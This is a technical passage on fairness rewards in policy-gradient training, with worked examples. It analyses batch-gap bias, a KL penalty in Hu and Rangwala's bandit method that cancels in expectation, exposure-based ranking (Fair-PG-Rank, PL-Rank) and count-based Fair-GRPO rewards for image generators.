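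A fixed penalty weight λ moves the two groups' approval cut-offs in opposite directions. Suppose accuracy is the share of the ten decisions that are correct, so that each correct decision adds 0.1, and the scores are the true chances of repaying. Approving someone with score p instead of refusing them changes expected accuracy by 0.1 × (2p − 1). The approval also lowers the reward by 0.2λ in group A and raises it by 0.2λ in group B. The reward is therefore highest if the bank approves people in A who score above 0.5 + λ and people in B who score above 0.5 − λ. With λ = 0.15, the cut-offs are 0.65 and 0.35, each group gets three loans, and the gap is zero.

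With λ = 1, the policy that maximises reward refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B, which turns a gap of 0.2 into a gap of 1 in the other direction. The per-decision rewards are correct only while A remains the favoured group, so the program has to take small steps and recheck the sign of the gap after each one.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al.) uses a similar idea without policy gradients. It turns fair classification into a series of cost-sensitive problems, in which errors on different examples carry different penalties, and combines the solutions into a randomised classifier. Other methods adjust the penalty for unfairness during training to keep unfairness within a limit.

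### Why small batches overstate the gap

With approval probabilities equal to the scores, group B gets more loans than group A in 16% of batches, and taking the absolute value of each batch's gap raises the average from 0.16 to 0.2445. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves more generally that, for a broad class of distances between two groups' predictions, the average distance measured in random batches is at least as large as the true distance, and in most cases larger.

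A program that trains on the shared reward minimises the quantity that equals 0.2445 here, and it can do so by making the policy less random. The table compares three policies for the same ten applicants.

| Policy | Expected gap | Average absolute gap of a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every score above 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Approve with probability equal to the score | 0.16 | 0.245 |
| Toss a fair coin for everyone | 0 | 0.246 |

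The coin treats the two groups identically but earns the worst fairness reward of the three. The threshold has the largest expected gap and earns the best. (As a lending policy the coin is useless, but accuracy has its own term in the reward.)

The effect also appears in the gradient. Lowering any approval probability in group A by 0.01 reduces the expected gap by 0.002. The same change reduces the average batch gap by 0.0012 for the applicant at 0.2 and by 0.0005 for the applicant at 0.9. In group B, raising a probability by 0.01 reduces the average batch gap by 0.0012 for the applicant at 0.8 and by 0.0005 for the applicant at 0.1. The shared reward therefore gives the largest gradients to changes that move a probability closer to 0 or 1. Contribution rewards remove noise but keep this bias, because they have the same expected gradient.

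With a squared gap, the two parts separate exactly:

E[g(S)²] = (E[g(S)])² + variance of g(S) = 0.0256 + 0.072 = 0.0976

Nearly three quarters of the average squared gap comes from the randomness of the decisions. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derived the corresponding formula for any number of groups and proposed subtracting an estimate of the part due to randomness. They were concerned with auditing finished models, where an inflated gap can lead a developer to retrain a model that needs no correction and make it worse for everyone. The inflation is largest for small groups, and some combinations of race and gender in the Adult dataset contain fewer than 50 people. On real data, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities, which were no longer significant after the correction.

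Whether 0.16 or 0.2445 is the right target depends on what the batch represents. If the bank makes only ten loan decisions, the applicants experience the gap among those ten, and reducing its average size is a sensible goal. If the ten are a training sample from thousands of applicants, most of the excess over 0.16 is due to the small sample size.

Rychener and colleagues measured how this bias harms training. They used smooth penalties rather than rewards, but their batch estimates had the same bias. In a simulated regression task, training with batches of 4 stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high loss. With batches of 50, the loss was still falling after 4,000 examples. An unbiased version of the penalty did well even with batches of 4. They also trained classifiers on a drug-use dataset with 1,413 training examples. Results with the biased penalty depended heavily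 on batch size, while the unbiased version gave high accuracy and low unfairness at nearly every size.

All this assumes random batches. If the program forms batches by branch or by date, the gap can be small in every batch but large overall. Suppose one branch has eight applicants from A and two from B and approves them all, while another has two from A and eight from B and refuses them all. The gap is zero in each branch, but the overall approval rate is 80% for A and 20% for B. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* therefore adds correction terms for varying group proportions when it derives a limit on the overall gap from limits on each batch.

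### Larger batches, running averages and paired samples

If we enlarge the batch but keep the same mix of scores, the average absolute gap falls from 0.2445 with five people per group to about 0.17 with 25 and 0.160 with 100. With 100, the bias is almost gone, but only because the true gap is large compared with the remaining noise. If training removed the true gap and left the policy just as random, the average absolute gap with 100 people per group would still be about 0.05. Getting it below 0.01 would take about 2,300 people per group.

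Experiments with smooth penalties suggest similar batch sizes. *fairret* (2023) compared the average value of one fairness penalty across batches of different sizes with its value on all 39,133 test examples. The two were close once batches had about 1,024 examples, and the experiments used 4,096 to be safe. With very small batches the penalty was "mostly meaningless", because some batches contained nobody from one of the groups. With a shared reward, large batches make it harder to tell which decisions mattered, so large batches work better with contribution or linearised rewards.

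A running average gets some of the benefit of a large batch from many small ones. After each batch, the bank could update its estimate u of the signed gap:

u ← 0.9u + 0.1 g(S)

It then uses the sign of u to set the linearised rewards. A single batch of ten puts group B ahead 16% of the time and shows a tie another 24% of the time. If the policy barely changes between batches, u has the wrong sign about 0.5% of the time, but if the policy changes quickly, u lags behind it. *Fairness via Adversarial Attribute Neighbourhood Robust Learning* (2022) and *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) both use running averages when the training objective applies a nonlinear function to an average that a small batch estimates poorly.

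The bias disappears completely if the bank squares the gap with the help of two independent batches, S₁ and S₂. Their chance errors are unrelated, so

E[g(S₁) g(S₂)] = E[g(S₁)] × E[g(S₂)] = 0.16² = 0.0256

Squaring the gap of one batch gives 0.0976 on average. The gradient takes the decisions from one batch, S₁, and the gap from another, S₂. Each approval in S₁ receives a reward of −2λg(S₂)/n for an applicant in group A and +2λg(S₂)/n for one in group B. With λ = 1, an approval in A receives −0.16 if S₂ has a gap of 0.4, and +0.08 if S₂ favours B by 0.2. The average penalty for an approval in A is 0.064, which is exactly the slope of the squared expected gap. Unlike the fixed penalty of 0.2, this penalty shrinks as the gap closes, so training is less likely to overshoot.

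Rychener and colleagues get the same effect from a single batch by comparing each person only with other people. This requires at least two people from each group, so their program adds examples until it has them. That stopping rule distorts the accuracy part of the loss, which they correct by reweighting some examples.

Some measures allow a different solution. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) warns that simply running its full-data algorithm on small batches fails to converge. It adds extra variables that turn the objective into an average over single examples. For the squared gap one extra variable w is enough, because

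(E[g])² = max over w of (2w E[g] − w²)

The right-hand side contains the gap only to the first power, so for any fixed w, a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of that side. The best w is the expected gap, and training w by gradient steps makes it a running average of the batch gaps. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that a related method converges at any batch size, even one, and reports that the method outperforms its rivals most when batches are small and there are many groups.

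### Early classifiers trained on group fairness

Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2021), in *Fair classification via Monte Carlo policy gradient method*, applied policy gradients to group fairness in classification. Their method directly optimises a group fairness measure and predictive performance, using random draws to estimate the gradient (hence "Monte Carlo"). They also proposed two techniques for reducing the variance of this estimate. They compared their models with seven others and reported a better trade-off between accuracy and unfairness.

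Hu and Rangwala published their bandit method for individual fairness in 2020, a year before Petrović and colleagues published what they believed was the first fair classification algorithm to handle non-differentiable constraints by reinforcement learning. The claim to be first therefore holds at most for group measures. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also dates the use of reinforcement learning for fair classification to 2021.

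Zhang and colleagues themselves give the gap to a different kind of decision. In their system, CFU, which builds on an earlier one called GetFair, the policy never decides about an applicant. It adjusts a classifier that someone has already trained for accuracy. At each step it looks at the classifier's parameters and chooses for each one whether to raise or lower it slightly. The program then runs the adjusted classifier on a whole tuning dataset and computes the reward

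R = λF + (1 − λ)U

where F is the average of several fairness measures, U is the average of several measures of usefulness such as accuracy, and λ lies between 0 and 1. REINFORCE trains the policy after each series of steps. The fairness score of the dataset now belongs to one update of the classifier, so the program does not have to divide it among applicants. The classifier can also keep its hard threshold, because only the choice of updates is random. The credit problem returns in another form, though, since a single reward has to guide a separate choice for every parameter.

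Zhang and colleagues tested CFU on six tasks with three types of model, using five fairness measures and three measures of usefulness. They reported an average improvement of 37.5% and better results than four competing methods. Those methods were complete systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding updates instead of single decisions.

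## What happens when the fairness reward does not depend on the decision taken?

A fairness penalty has no effect on the expected update if it is the same whichever decision the policy draws. The reward that Hu and Rangwala built in 2020 has such a penalty. They built it to show that a fairness criterion need not be differentiable, and they used individual fairness, which seems to avoid the problem of dividing one gap among many decisions because a designer can compute it for one person at a time.

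### Individual fairness without a metric

The definition by Dwork and colleagues needs a metric that records how different two people are. Hu and Rangwala avoid this by comparing each person only with themselves. They ask what the model would decide about the same file if the person belonged to the other group. Write s for the person's group and s′ for the other one. Metric-free individual fairness requires

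D(P(Ŷ | x, s), P(Ŷ | x, s′)) < ε

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are and ε is a small number.

Counterfactual fairness, an older definition, also involves a hypothetical change of group, but the rest of the applicant's file can change as a result. If employers underpay people in group B, an applicant from B would have had a higher income as a member of A, and the model has to treat both versions of the applicant alike. Constructing the second version requires a causal model of how group membership affects income, and Hu and Rangwala object that many of the assumptions in such models are untestable. Their own definition keeps the rest of the file fixed, so it needs no causal assumptions.

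It is also a much weaker requirement, because any model that ignores the applicant's group satisfies it exactly, even if the applicant's file reflects discrimination. The policy that approves each of the ten loan applicants with a probability equal to their score satisfies it as long as the scores don't use the group, although the policy's expected demographic parity gap is 0.16.

### Cooperative contextual bandits

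Hu and Rangwala call their two-policy algorithm cooperative contextual bandits. Each policy is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the program draws each decision from the policy for the person's own group. In symbols, the reward is

r(a) = c(a) − λ KL(π_s(x), π_s′(x))

where c(a) is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The program then updates the person's own policy by the REINFORCE rule and leaves the other policy alone until it reaches someone from the other group.

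They also prove that if the rewards and the first two derivatives of log π are bounded, the average squared length of the gradient over T steps is at most a constant divided by T. They call this linear convergence, but that term usually means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which is faster. The proof assumes that the program follows the exact gradient and that each decision's reward stays fixed during training. But the algorithm follows a noisy estimate of the gradient from a single decision, and the KL part of the reward changes whenever either policy does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the two policies move closer together.

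### Why the penalty cancels

Once the program has run a file through both networks, it can calculate the KL divergence before it draws a decision. Call this number K. The expected update is proportional to

E[(c(a) − λK) ∇log π_s(a | x)] = E[c(a) ∇log π_s(a | x)] − λK E[∇log π_s(a | x)]

The last average is zero, by the same identity that lets us subtract a baseline without changing the expected gradient. The first term on the right is the gradient of the probability of a correct decision. So for any pair of policies, the expected update is the same at every value of λ and follows only the gradient of accuracy.

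Suppose an applicant who would repay belongs to group A, whose policy approves the file with probability 0.7, and group B's policy would approve the same file with probability 0.4. Then K = 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) = 0.184. The policy has the same single parameter θ as in the earlier example.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample after approval | 0.30 | −0.25 | −5.21 |
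| Sample after refusal | 0 | 1.29 | 12.87 |
| Average sample | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0.019 | 0.50 | 69 |
| True slope of the expected reward | 0.21 | −2.42 | −26.1 |

With λ = 10, the program should lower the approval probability towards 0.4, but on average it raises the probability. The average gradient estimate is 0.21, while the true gradient is −2.42. The difference is the missing term, −λ∇K. The penalty affects only the variance of the estimate, which grows roughly with λ².

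Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, had already published the correct gradient for a bandit with a KL penalty. Their formula differentiates the divergence explicitly. They also point out that in a sequence of decisions, the KL penalty at the current step does not depend on the current decision, although later penalties may. An exact KL penalty can therefore still carry some signal through later steps, but a contextual bandit has no later steps.

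Because the experiments used KL divergence, they also could not test the claim about non-differentiable criteria. KL is a smooth function of the policies' probabilities, so ordinary gradient training could have used it. The only part of the reward without a useful derivative is c(a), which concerns accuracy.

This argument follows from the published algorithm, but a program may implement the formula differently. For example, if automatic differentiation treated the reward in r(a) log π_s(a | x) as a variable, the gradient would include −λ log π_s(a | x) ∇K. Since log probabilities are negative, this term would push the two policies apart.

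### Models that give everyone the same answer

Hu and Rangwala tested the algorithm on Adult, COMPAS and two smaller or less biased datasets, German credit ratings and hospital stays. They compared it with logistic regression, which has no fairness constraint, and with three fairness methods. They measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap (which they call discrimination) and consistency, which is close to 1 when people with similar records get the same prediction. They tried four network sizes and ten values of λ, from 10 to 100. They then chose among the resulting models on separate validation data, once for the smallest gap and once for the largest value of accuracy minus gap.

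| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8387 | 0.1873 | 0.8307 |
| Adult | Bandits, smallest gap | 0.7544 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| Adult | Bandits, accuracy minus gap | 0.8165 | 0.0077 | 0.8341 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.6878 | 0.2859 | 0.7493 |
| COMPAS | Bandits, smallest gap | 0.4768 | 0.0031 | 0.9960 |
| COMPAS | Bandits, accuracy minus gap | 0.6254 | 0.0145 | 0.7272 |

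The models chosen for the smallest gap give nearly everyone the same prediction. Hu and Rangwala ran each of the two policies alone on all the test data. One policy had a gap of 0.0000 and a consistency of 1.0000 on both datasets, as a constant prediction would. Its accuracy was 0.7543 on Adult and 0.4749 on COMPAS. The full models scored almost the same. On COMPAS, the full model's accuracy was 0.4768, and reversing all its predictions would have raised it to 0.5232.

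Two policies that both ignore the file can produce similar results without having learned anything about fairness. The similar results here therefore don't establish that either policy could be used alone after training, although they were taken as a sign of this.

Selecting models by accuracy minus gap produced much better ones. On both datasets, the bandits then had the smallest gap of the five methods, and on Adult their accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points below that of logistic regression. The other two datasets are less informative. On German credit, the bandits reached 0.7000 accuracy, not far above the 0.6850 of a constant prediction, while logistic regression reached 0.7700. On hospital stays, no method did noticeably better than a constant prediction.

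### What could explain the smaller gap on Adult?

A penalty with no expected effect should not have cut the gap on Adult from 0.1873 to 0.0077. The published results suggest several explanations but don't show which is correct.

Weak learning alone does not explain the bandits' results. Suppose a program used logistic regression for a random share of people and a constant prediction for the rest. To match the bandits' accuracy of 0.8165, it would have to use logistic regression for about 74% of people. Its gap would then be about 0.138, far more than the bandits' gap of 0.0077.

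The noise from the penalty may itself have affected the policies. A correct decision earns 1, and even the smallest fairness weight in the experiments was 10. The noise is proportional to K, so it shrinks as the two policies approach agreement. A random walk tends to spend more time where its steps are smaller, which could keep the policies close together even though nothing pushes them together on average. However, Hu and Rangwala's plots show the accumulated reward rising throughout training on all four datasets. The penalty in the plotted runs must therefore have averaged less than the reward for correct decisions, which limits how much noise it could have added.

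Even if the policies agreed, that would not explain a small gap. Hu and Rangwala also predicted which university students would get a low grade in a course. In that experiment, the logistic regression used only earlier grades, not gender or race, so it satisfied metric-free individual fairness exactly. Its gap between men and women in computer science courses was still 0.1007.

Selection is a more direct explanation. With forty combinations of network size and λ, noisy training would produce many different pairs of policies. Each policy predicts a high income at its own rate, and in some pairs the two groups' rates will nearly match by chance. Choosing by accuracy minus gap favours those pairs. In the bank example, cut-offs of 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B similarly eliminate the gap. Such a model would violate metric-free individual fairness, because an applicant who scores 0.5 would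 get a loan only if they belonged to group B. Swapping the two policies would reveal this, but Hu and Rangwala report that test only for the near-constant models.

A run with λ = 0 and the same selection procedure would help separate these explanations. If the gap were still small, the penalty would not be responsible. Otherwise, the next test would be to add random noise of the same size as the penalty's.

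### Two ways to restore the fairness signal

The simplest repair replaces the divergence with the log-ratio of the two probabilities for the decision drawn:

r(a) = c(a) − λ log[π_s(a | x) / π_s′(a | x)]

The log-ratio depends on the decision, and its average over the policy's decisions is exactly K. To prove that it gives the right gradient, differentiate K with respect to the parameters of the policy being updated, π_s. The other policy does not contain these parameters, so the product rule gives

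∇K = Σ ∇π_s(a | x) log[π_s(a | x) / π_s′(a | x)] + Σ π_s(a | x) ∇log π_s(a | x)

The second sum is zero by the baseline identity. Rewriting the first sum as an average over decisions gives

∇K = E[log[π_s(a | x) / π_s′(a | x)] ∇log π_s(a | x)]

The program can treat the log-ratio as a constant, even though it depends on θ, because its derivative would contribute only the second sum, which is zero.

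For the applicant above, the log-ratio is log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 for an approval and log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 for a refusal. Multiplying these by 0.3 and −0.7 gives samples of 0.168 and 0.485. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of approval and refusal, is 0.263, which is the slope of K. Multiplying it by −λ = −10 gives the missing −2.63. The log-ratio and K have the same average, so the two versions of the reward do too, and a plot of average reward would not show which one a program was using.

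*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives a related formula for softmax policies. The slope of K with respect to the score of option a, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, is

π_s(a | x) (log[π_s(a | x) / π_s′(a | x)] − K)

Here K, which is Hu and Rangwala's entire penalty, is the baseline for the log-ratio. Tang and Munos call this baseline near-optimal, but for this applicant it gives a higher variance than using no baseline.

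When both policies learn, group A's policy reduces KL(π_A, π_B) on group A's files, while group B's policy reduces KL(π_B, π_A) on group B's files. Because KL divergence is not symmetric and each policy treats the other as fixed, the two do not follow the gradient of one shared objective, even with the repair.

The second fix is to differentiate K directly and use the reward only for accuracy. For a yes-or-no decision, this means summing two terms, and it adds no sampling noise. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) does the same over a language model's entire vocabulary, because the full sum gives a more accurate gradient than an estimate from a single sampled word.

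*Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, another 2020 paper by Hu and Rangwala, used direct differentiation. It kept the two networks and the KL term but trained the networks with an ordinary classification loss. Both papers used the same student data and reported identical baseline results, so their methods can be roughly compared. Across five subjects, with gender and race tested separately, the directly differentiated version had a smaller gap in eight of ten cases and higher accuracy in seven. Its average gap was 0.011, against 0.028 for the bandits. Its networks also had an extra hidden layer and a different accuracy loss, so the improvement may not come from the gradient alone.

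### Evidence from language models

The opposite omission in language-model training is to differentiate the sampled log-ratio instead of using it as a reward, and the resulting penalty also has no effect in expectation. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the baseline identity too. It proves that, if the samples come from the current policy, using the log-ratio as a reward gives the correct gradient, as does differentiating half its square.

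Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the error in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training two language models on mathematics problems. With a penalty whose expected gradient was zero, stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty. At other penalty weights, training became unstable, and the researchers suggest that the added variance caused this. This makes it more plausible that noise affected Hu and Rangwala's results, but the two kinds of noise differ, because the noise in the language models does not fade as the policy approaches the reference model.

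Shah and colleagues also compared the log-ratio reward with a common alternative that has a biased gradient but trains stably. For one model, at a low penalty weight, the log-ratio reward gave average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests outside the training task.

If the decisions come from an older version of the policy, the log-ratio reward needs the same correction ρ as in PPO. *SWE-OPD* (2026), on training coding agents, shows that this restores the KL gradient exactly if the program does not clip ρ.

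### When the criterion has no formula

Neither repair works for a human auditor's verdict, because both need the formula for the divergence. If the auditor judges whether the two policies treat a file similarly enough, the verdict is again the same for an approval and a refusal, so it provides no signal for the score-function gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that, for language models, the gradient is close to zero when the rewards for different outputs to the same prompt vary little.

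The auditor could instead judge the decision itself. For example, the program could draw a second decision on the same file from the other group's policy and subtract λ when the two differ. This penalty depends on the decision taken, so it can guide training, but it does not necessarily make the two policies' approval probabilities equal. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the decisions differ 54% of the time. Lowering 0.7 to 0.4 reduces this to 48%, and lowering it to zero reduces it to 40%. The penalty therefore favours a policy that always refuses this applicant over one that matches the other policy exactly.

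## How is fairness rewarded in rankings and generated images?

There are too many possible long rankings and generated pictures to list, so a program has to learn from samples. Fairness also takes a different form in these tasks than in lending. People near the bottom of a ranking get less attention, rather than being denied a loan, and gender balance in generated pictures can be measured only across a set of them.

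### Exposure and merit

Singh and Joachims illustrate their ranking method, Fair-PG-Rank, with ten job candidates. A model estimates that an employer would invite each of the five men to an interview with probability 0.89 and each of the five women with probability 0.88. Sorting by these probabilities ranks every man above every woman.

How much this matters depends on the attention each position gets. The position weight v_j is the share of users who look at position j. Singh and Joachims make it proportional to 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the top five positions and between 0.36 and 0.29 for the others. A candidate's exposure is their average position weight over the rankings the policy produces. After sorting, the men's average exposure is 0.590 and the women's is 0.319, so the men get about 1.85 times as much attention for a 1% advantage in estimated relevance.

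Singh and Joachims want exposure to be proportional to merit, which can be relevance itself or some function of it, such as its square. For these candidates, that means exposures of 0.457 for the men and 0.452 for the women. A randomised policy can achieve this by listing the men first 51% of the time and the women first 49%. This lowers the ranking's usefulness, measured as the sum of relevance times position weight, by less than 0.2%.

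Such a policy can still be unfair to individuals. If the order among the men never changes, the top man has an average exposure of 0.68 and the bottom man 0.34, although they are equally relevant. No single order can give equally relevant people equal exposure, because one of them has to come first. Equal exposure requires randomising the order or showing different orders to different users.

Exact proportionality is often impossible. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 1 and nine have a relevance of 0.01. One of the nine must take second place, and then gets 63 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the best candidate. Singh and Joachims don't count this as unfair, since nobody loses by it. Their disparity measure penalises only excess exposure for the side with more merit:

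D = max(0, v(A)/M_A − v(B)/M_B)

Here A is the group with the higher average merit M, and v is a group's average exposure. For the sorted list, D = 0.590/0.89 − 0.319/0.88 = 0.30. The version for individuals applies the same formula to pairs of candidates and averages the results.

Because the measure is one-sided, a policy that always lists the women first also has a disparity of zero, even though the women then get 1.85 times the men's exposure. Fair-PG-Rank maximises U − λD, where U is the ranking's usefulness, D is the disparity and λ is the fairness weight. The usefulness term prevents the women-first policy, because listing the men first is slightly more useful. If the policy can only choose how often to list each gender first, the best choice is the 51/49 mixture for any λ above about 0.02. The measure also bases merit on relevance estimates, which Singh and Joachims note may themselves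 be biased by gender. A disparity of zero would then preserve that bias.

### The gradient of an average exposure

Fair-PG-Rank needs a policy that gives every order a probability, and these probabilities have to vary smoothly with θ. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the ranking from the top. A scoring model gives each candidate i a score h_i. The chance of taking the next free place is exp(h_i) divided by the sum of the same quantity over everyone not yet placed. If exp(h) is 3, 2 and 1 for candidates A, B and C, the order A, B, C has probability

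3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 1/3

The logarithm of this product is a sum that can be differentiated with respect to every score, as the score-function gradient requires. The scale of the scores controls how random the policy is. If we multiply them all by 100, the policy almost always returns the list sorted by score.

Oosterhuis (2021) explains in *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* that a program can sample a whole ranking at once instead of filling the places one at a time. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate, adds −log(−log u) to the candidate's score and sorts the candidates by the results. The resulting rankings have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

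The disparity is a non-linear function of expected exposure, because max(0, ·) has a kink at zero. For the ten candidates, the chain rule gives

∇D = E[(v_r(men)/0.89 − v_r(women)/0.88) ∇log π(r)]

if the expected difference in exposure per unit of merit is positive, and ∇D = 0 otherwise. Here v_r(men) is the men's average position weight in the single ranking r. The program draws several rankings and averages the difference to decide whether the penalty applies. If it does, each ranking's reward includes −λ times its own difference.

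The program has to average the difference over rankings before applying the max. In the 51/49 mixture, the difference is 0.30 when the men come first and negative when the women do, and the average is zero. If the program applied the max to each ranking separately, the mixture would have an average disparity of 0.15, while always listing the women first would have none, so the program would train the policy away from the fair mixture. Small batches of loan decisions overstate the demographic parity gap for the same reason. Some of this bias remains in Fair-PG-Rank, because with only ten sampled rankings, the estimated difference can have the wrong sign.

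### Experiments with Fair-PG-Rank

Singh and Joachims first checked that policy gradients can learn to rank. They trained on 19,944 Yahoo search queries without a fairness term and measured NDCG on the top ten results. NDCG adds up the relevance of the results, with more weight on higher positions, and divides by the best possible total. A linear policy scored 0.761, against 0.759 for a standard linear method that optimises a smooth bound. A small neural network scored 0.771. Boosted decision trees scored higher, at 0.790, but they are a different kind of model, so the gap may not be due to the training method.

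They then simulated a biased feature. Each document's relevance was the sum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. For documents from a minority group, the program replaced x₂ with zero, so a model that used x₂ would underrate them. The scoring model was θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. With a small λ, training gave both features similar weights. As λ grew, θ₁ became much larger than θ₂, and the policy became more random.

One competing method estimated relevance by ordinary regression and adjusted the rankings afterwards. Increasing its fairness weight made its rankings less fair, because it treated the biased estimates as true merit. Fair-PG-Rank avoided this because its training data contained the true relevance of the minority documents, so it could measure how much exposure they were losing. In practice, the recorded relevance may also be biased, and Fair-PG-Rank would then lose this advantage.

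On the Yahoo data, raising λ eventually reduced individual disparity to zero but lowered NDCG, and results on new queries closely followed those on the training queries. Yahoo's data has no suitable groups of people, so Singh and Joachims tested group fairness on the German credit records. They created a ranking task by repeatedly drawing ten applicants, with about four uncreditworthy applicants for each creditworthy one, and used gender as the group. Fair-PG-Rank again reduced disparity at the expense of NDCG, with similar results over five runs, while two earlier methods did not achieve this trade-off. The credit dataset contains only 1,000 people, and the experiments did not involve a real ranking service.

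### Credit for each place in the ranking

Fair-PG-Rank gives one reward to the whole ranking, which brings back the credit problem. Suppose three candidates have relevances of 1, 0 and 0, and the policy happens to put the good one first. The reward of 1 then multiplies the gradient of all three placements, so the update also favours the order of the two irrelevant candidates. Oosterhuis points out that a placement cannot affect the reward from places already filled. The estimate stays unbiased if each placement gets only the reward from its own place downwards:

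∇U = E[Σ_k ∇log π(r_k | r_1, …, r_{k−1}) × Σ_{j≥k} v_j ρ_j]

where r_k is the candidate in place k and ρ_j is the relevance of the candidate in place j. In the example, the three placements now get 1, 0 and 0.

The chain rule turns an exposure penalty into a reward per unit of each person's exposure, which plays the same role as the linearised rewards for loan approvals. For the ten candidates, one unit of exposure changes the total reward by −λ/(5 × 0.89) if it goes to a man and by +λ/(5 × 0.88) if it goes to a woman. With λ = 1, these changes are −0.225 and +0.227. They are correct only while the men have the excess exposure.

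PL-Rank, the algorithm Oosterhuis built on this idea, also uses the known form of the Plackett-Luce probabilities. It needed fewer sampled rankings than the plain policy gradient, which had trouble converging with fewer than 1,000 samples per query. Singh and Joachims had obtained usable results with ten, though on a different setup. A later version, in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling* (2022), reduced the work per sampled ranking from about DK steps to D + K log D, where D is the number of documents and K the length of the ranking. For 1,000 documents and a list of 100, this means roughly 2,000 steps instead of 100,000. *Low-variance estimation in the Plackett-Luce model via quasi-Monte Carlo sampling* (2022) reduces the noise by replacing independent random draws with numbers that cover their range more evenly.

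The fast algorithm turned out to be numerically fragile. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, found that some of its intermediate values can become so large or so small that the computer loses precision. Over many passes through the data, this caused severe instability. Their replacement subtracts a baseline, which PL-Rank did not, and sums exactly where the options are few enough. A list of 1,000 documents has an astronomical number of orders but only 1,000 possible first places, so the program can calculate the expected reward from first place without sampling:

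U ≈ v₁ Σ_d π(d first) ρ_d + sampled reward from the other places

They then extended the idea to lower places in the ranking. The new method learned faster than PL-Rank and reached better rankings, without using extra computing time on graphics processors.

It also makes fairness terms easier to write. The program estimates each document's exposure and its gradient, and the designer supplies any differentiable function of exposure. For example, (v_i M_j − v_j M_i)² is zero when the exposures of i and j are proportional to their merits, and avoids division by zero when a document has no merit. For fairness terms, Oosterhuis and colleagues report that it simplifies programming without reducing effectiveness, so the large gains in ranking quality apply to ordinary relevance. Squaring an estimated exposure creates the same small-sample bias as squaring an estimated gap.

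### How GRPO trains an image generator

Many text-to-image models start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps. To train such a model with policy gradients, the program treats each step as a decision, which must be random and have a probability that the program can calculate. Some generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise, so their steps, like decisions made by a hard threshold, are not random. The training method Flow-GRPO makes them random by adding fresh noise at every step while preserving the overall distribution of pictures.

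GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems, needs only a score for each finished picture. It calculates a picture's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the group of pictures generated for the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. This advantage multiplies the log-probability gradient of every step that led to the picture. Training also uses PPO's clipping, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original generator. If all the pictures in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

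### Rewards based on counts

Prompts such as "a photo of a person" often produce people of mostly one gender or race. Fair-GRPO, a method from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, pays the generator for pictures from categories that are scarce in the current group. An automatic classifier labels each of the N pictures. If N_k of them belong to category k, each one earns

r = log[(N − N_k) / N_k]

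If ten pictures show eight men and two women, each picture of a man gets a reward of log(2/8) = −1.39 and each picture of a woman gets log(8/2) = +1.39. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages of −0.5 and +2. Fair-GRPO uses running averages for each prompt, so its advantages would differ somewhat. With five men and five women, both rewards are zero.

With more than two categories, the reward in a balanced group is no longer zero. If 20 pictures contain four from each of five race categories, every picture gets a reward of log(16/4) = 1.39. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward across categories. They also limit each reward to between −5 and 5, because it would otherwise become extremely large when a category is nearly absent. A picture's total reward is the sum of its rewards for gender, age and race.

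They measured fairness by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. For eight men and two women, it is 0.72. Their overall index combines a score for neutral prompts with a score for prompts that contain loaded adjectives, such as "aggressive", "poor" and "professional". The two scores can differ greatly. Among eight generators, SDXL scored best on neutral prompts (0.819) but second-worst on loaded ones (0.287).

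Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised the index from 0.5211 to 0.6772. Two earlier debiasing methods reached 0.577 and 0.579 on the same model. The score for neutral prompts rose from 0.732 to 0.822, and the score for loaded prompts rose from 0.371 to 0.558. The score for how well pictures match their prompts rose slightly, from 0.2288 to 0.2317, while their visual appeal rating fell slightly, from 5.79 to 5.76.

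The improvement was uneven. Gender entropy rose from 0.05 to 0.45 for "aggressive", but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for "professional" and from 0.40 to 0.31 for "successful". The same classifiers supplied both the training rewards and the final measurements, so part of the gain could reflect their errors. Because the reward treats gender and race separately, it can also miss imbalances in their combinations. For example, a group of 20 pictures with ten men, ten women and four people from each race category counts as perfectly balanced on both, even if all the White people are men and all the Black people are women.

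### Why a picture scored alone cannot earn a reward for balance

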